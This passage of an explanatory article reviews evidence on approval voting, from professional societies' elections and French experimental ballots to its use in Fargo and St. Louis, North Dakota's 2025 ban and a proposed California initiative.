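Feerst would probably have lost that year even without the reform. The winner received 10,738 bullet votes (ballots approving no one else), while the table counts only 10,698 ballots that approved Feerst, alone or with others. So Feerst could not have beaten the winner if every voter had cast a single vote for someone they approved. But the ballots do not show whether the winner would have beaten the board's other nominee, who finished second.

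The IEEE abandoned approval voting in 2002. Its executive director said that "few of our members were using it" and that it no longer seemed necessary. In 1988, 38 percent of voters had marked more than one name, so either the practice had declined by 2002 or the institute considered that share small. Brams warned the institute that the problem of crowded races might "come back to haunt you some day." According to Brams and Fishburn, no other society that had adopted the rule had rescinded it as of 2003.

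### Checking winners against rankings

The Institute of Management Sciences ran the most informative of these tests before it adopted approval voting. In 1985 it sent members an official ballot that allowed one vote and a nonbinding approval ballot that also asked for a ranking. About 85 percent of those who voted returned both. In one contest, candidate C won the official vote with 835 votes to B's 827 and A's 166. On the approval ballots, B received 1,038 approvals, C 908 and A 417. Brams and Fishburn report that adjusting for the missing approval ballots puts B ahead of C by 170 approvals.

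In the rankings, however, B and C tied at 914 each once Brams and Fishburn had counted the preferences of A's supporters and estimated those of the few who had expressed none. They conclude that approval voting picked the candidate with broader acceptance.

That conclusion depends on where the extra marks came from. If everyone approved the candidate they had voted for, about 40 percent of C's supporters also marked B, but only about 22 percent of B's supporters also marked C. This difference accounts for about nine-tenths of B's lead. C's supporters may have liked B more than B's supporters liked C, which would make B the better compromise, or they may have applied a lower standard for approval. The rankings cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because they do not measure how much voters liked their second choices.

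The 1999 election of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare was also close. The approval winner led by two votes, but according to rankings collected at the same time, the runner-up would have won a two-way vote by four. In 2003 Brams and Fishburn knew of no other election in which approval voting had failed to elect a Condorcet winner. This is encouraging, but very few societies collected the rankings needed to detect such a failure.

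Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct rankings from approval ballots. In *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) examined ten three-candidate elections, some of them mock elections. They assumed that every voter ranks all the candidates and marks some number of names from the top of that ranking, and that this number is unrelated to the ranking itself. Under these assumptions, ballots with one mark show how often voters rank each candidate first, and ballots with two marks show how often they rank each candidate last.

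In the 1985 contest, for example, B had 350 of the 706 bullet votes, or 50 percent, and C had 290, or 41 percent. Of the 722 ballots with two marks, 105 left out B and 175 left out C, which implies that 15 percent of voters ranked B last and 24 percent ranked C last. With three candidates, these shares are enough to calculate Borda scores, and B has the highest. They do not show whether A's supporters preferred B or C, so B's share of a two-way vote against C could be anywhere from just under 50 percent to about 59 percent.

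Seven of the ten elections fit the assumptions. In all seven, the approval winner was also the Borda winner, and Regenwetter and Grofman found strong evidence that approval voting would have selected the Condorcet winner where one existed. Only one of the seven allowed a majority cycle.

The weak point is the assumption that how voters rank the candidates is unrelated to how many they mark. In the 1985 contest, C was slightly ahead of B in first choices in the official vote, but B was well ahead among bullet votes because B's supporters were more likely to mark only one candidate.

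Regenwetter and colleagues later showed how much the results depend on such assumptions. They compared this model with another in which voters have two-level preferences. Under the second model the approval winner is always the Condorcet winner, so agreement between the two winners is not evidence for approval voting. Both models could be applied to nine elections, and they agreed fully in only three. In the other six, the first model left several majority rankings possible or found ties that the second did not.

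The MAA's ballots show why reconstruction is so uncertain. The winner, A, received 183 more marks than the runner-up, C (1,267 to 1,084), but at least 1,742 voters (44 percent) marked neither candidate. If 56 percent of these voters preferred C, and those who marked both A and C split evenly, C would have beaten A in a two-way vote.

The ballots are better evidence on another worry, that approval voting elects bland candidates whom nobody much likes. In *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies*, Brams and Fishburn (1992) compared voters who marked few names with voters who marked many. In 12 of 16 elections, the same candidate led in both groups. In the other four, the winner did better among voters who marked few names. A winner who depended entirely on lukewarm second choices would have done better among voters who marked many.

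### Mock ballots at French presidential elections

Societies hold low-key elections, and their members are not typical voters. To test approval voting in a national contest, French researchers have set up experimental polling stations next to official ones during the first round of presidential elections, which officially use a two-round runoff.

Laslier and Van der Straeten helped run the first large experiment in April 2002, in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in Orsay, near Paris. They wrote to registered voters beforehand to explain the rule. After casting their official votes, people could go to a second room and mark as many of the 16 candidates as they liked. The room had the usual booths, envelopes and ballot boxes.

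Baujard and Igersheim (2010), in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, report that 2,597 people took part in 2002, or 78 percent of those who voted officially at the participating stations. They repeated the experiment in 2007 at six stations in Cigné, Louvigny and Illkirch-Graffenstaden, with 2,836 participants, or 62 percent. Only 10 participants in 2002 and 23 in 2007 spoiled their ballots. Marking several names is evidently not hard, though a valid ballot does not prove that the voter understood how the marks would affect the result.

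The candidates finished in a different order in the mock approval votes than in the official first rounds. In 2002 the nationalist Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round. Laslier and Van der Straeten found that Le Pen and the sitting president, Jacques Chirac, received more official votes per approval than their rivals. In 2007 the centrist François Bayrou finished third in the official first round but first in the approval vote. Campaign polls suggested that Bayrou would have beaten either finalist, so the approval result was probably better by Condorcet's standard.

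Another experiment took place in three municipalities in 2012. *Vote par approbation, vote par note* reports that the approval ranking again differed from the official one, and that letting voters grade the candidates increased the difference. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim, Lebon and colleagues, 2014) found that both kinds of ballot helped candidates with broad appeal and hurt polarizing ones.

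The 2017 experiment shows in the most detail which candidates the same voters approved. In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and Lebon (2020) analyzed 3,812 usable ballots from 13 polling stations in four cities. Participants also reported their official votes, which let the researchers weight the ballots to match the national first-round result.

| Candidate | Official vote | Official rank | Approval, weighted | Approval rank |
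|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron (center) | 24.0% | 1 | 47.3% | 1 |
| Marine Le Pen (nationalist right) | 21.3% | 2 | 28.7% | 5 |
| François Fillon (conservative) | 20.0% | 3 | 31.3% | 4 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 19.6% | 4 | 40.2% | 2 |
| Benoît Hamon (Socialist) | 6.4% | 5 | 37.0% | 3 |

Fewer than one in fifteen voters chose Hamon in the official election, but more than a third approved of him. Among participants, 65 percent of Mélenchon's voters and 54 percent of Macron's also approved of Hamon. Baujard and Lebon infer that many voters liked Hamon but gave their only official vote to someone with a better chance.

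Macron beat Le Pen by 66 to 34 percent in the official second round, an independent check that agrees with their places in the approval vote. There is no such check for Mélenchon or Hamon.

After weighting, voters approved an average of about 2.5 of the 11 candidates. Among supporters of each of the five candidates in the table, fewer than 23 percent cast bullet votes. That is far below the rates in the societies' elections, partly because voters had more candidates to choose from. Another reason is probably that the ballots did not count, so Mélenchon's supporters could approve Hamon without risking Mélenchon's defeat. The candidates had also campaigned under the official rule, and some would have sought wider support if approvals had counted.

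Participants were also volunteers, from places that the researchers had not chosen to represent France. Orsay, for example, is home to many scientists, who may be unusually willing to join an experiment. Weighting corrects for how many of each candidate's supporters took part, but not for differences between them and the supporters who stayed away. The correction is large for Le Pen. The percentages that Baujard and Lebon report for her voters fit a group of only 176 people, less than 5 percent of the sample, weighted to represent 21 percent of the national electorate.

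Some findings could hold even if the bias were considerable. Le Pen's own voters account for about 21 points of her 28.7 percent approval, and just under 10 percent of other voters approved of her. With the other scores unchanged, she would have needed approval from more than 20 percent of other voters to overtake Hamon, twice the measured share. She would have needed only about 13 percent to overtake Fillon, so her place behind him is much less certain.

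### Fargo and St. Louis

Public elections have real stakes, but less data on them has been published. Fargo, North Dakota, became the first American city to adopt approval voting when 63 percent of voters backed it in a 2018 ballot measure. In 2015, a candidate had won a seat on the city commission with 22 percent of the vote in a six-way race. The city first used approval voting in June 2020, to fill two commission seats from seven candidates.

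Fargo's 2022 race for mayor is a better test because it had a single winner. Voters marked an average of about 1.6 of the seven candidates, and the incumbent won with an estimated 65 percent approval. In the same day's race for two commission seats, which had 15 candidates, voters marked an average of about 3.1.

In November 2020, St. Louis, Missouri, adopted a nonpartisan primary with approval ballots. The two candidates with the most approvals advance to a general election a few weeks later. The city has elected two mayors this way.

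| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57% | 33% |
| Cara Spencer | 46% | 68% |
| Third place | Lewis Reed, 39% | Michael Butler, 25% |
| Fourth place | Andrew Jones, 14% | Andrew Jones, 14% |
| Marks per ballot | about 1.6 | about 1.4 |
| General election | Jones 52%, Spencer 48% | Spencer 64%, Jones 36% |

The general election shows how the approval leader fares in a two-way vote. The leader won both times, but by a smaller margin than in the approval vote. Jones led Spencer by 11 points in the 2021 primary and by 4 in the general election. Spencer's lead in 2025 fell from 35 points to 28. The comparison is imperfect because different people may have voted in the two rounds, and some may have changed their minds.

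Approval ballots do not record rankings, so the returns do not show whether an eliminated candidate would have won a two-way vote. Reed finished seven points behind Spencer in 2021, but nobody can tell whether he would have beaten her or Jones head to head.

We cannot calculate the rate of bullet voting from candidates' totals either. The 2021 average of 1.56 marks per ballot could mean that 44 percent of voters marked one name and the rest marked two, or that 81 percent marked one and the rest marked all four. For 2025 the range is 60 to 87 percent. To narrow these ranges, officials would have to publish the number of ballots with each combination of marks, which the IEEE's data include.

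### The North Dakota ban and the California initiative

North Dakota's legislature passed a bill to ban approval voting in 2023. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it, citing home rule and citizens' control of their local government, and the legislature failed to override the veto. In April 2025 Burgum's successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a ban on both approval voting and ranked-choice voting, which ended Fargo's use of approval voting.

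Supporters of the ban wanted one familiar voting method throughout the state and argued that alternatives confuse voters. Opponents replied that Fargo's residents had chosen the rule themselves and that it affected only their own elections. The low rates of spoiled ballots in France suggest that approval voting does not confuse voters about how to mark a ballot. But the two sides mainly disagreed about who should choose a city's voting method, and evidence about who wins under approval voting cannot settle that.

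Other organizations have chosen to stop using approval voting. The Independent Party of Oregon used it to choose nominees in several elections from 2011 to 2016. No candidate in the party's 2016 presidential preference vote had more than 32 percent approval, and the party did not identify a nominee. It switched to STAR voting in 2020.

The largest current proposal is in California, where all candidates for a state or congressional office already compete in one primary and the top two advance. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) proposes to let primary voters mark any number of candidates and to leave the general election unchanged. Its main example is the June 2026 primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the two who advanced received 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote.

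California Approves also cites St. Louis, where it says mayoral candidates advanced with 32 percent before the reform and with 57 and 68 percent after it. This comparison makes approval voting look better than it should, because percentages tend to rise when voters can mark more candidates, even if nobody's opinion changes. The two later figures also cover only the candidates who finished first. In 2025 the second finalist, the sitting mayor, advanced with 33 percent.

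Winger (2026), in *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, reported on November 19 that the initiative's sponsors had received permission to circulate their petition. They have 180 days from the date of the state's official summary to collect 546,651 signatures. The measure has not yet qualified for the ballot, and its sponsors are aiming for the November 2028 general election.
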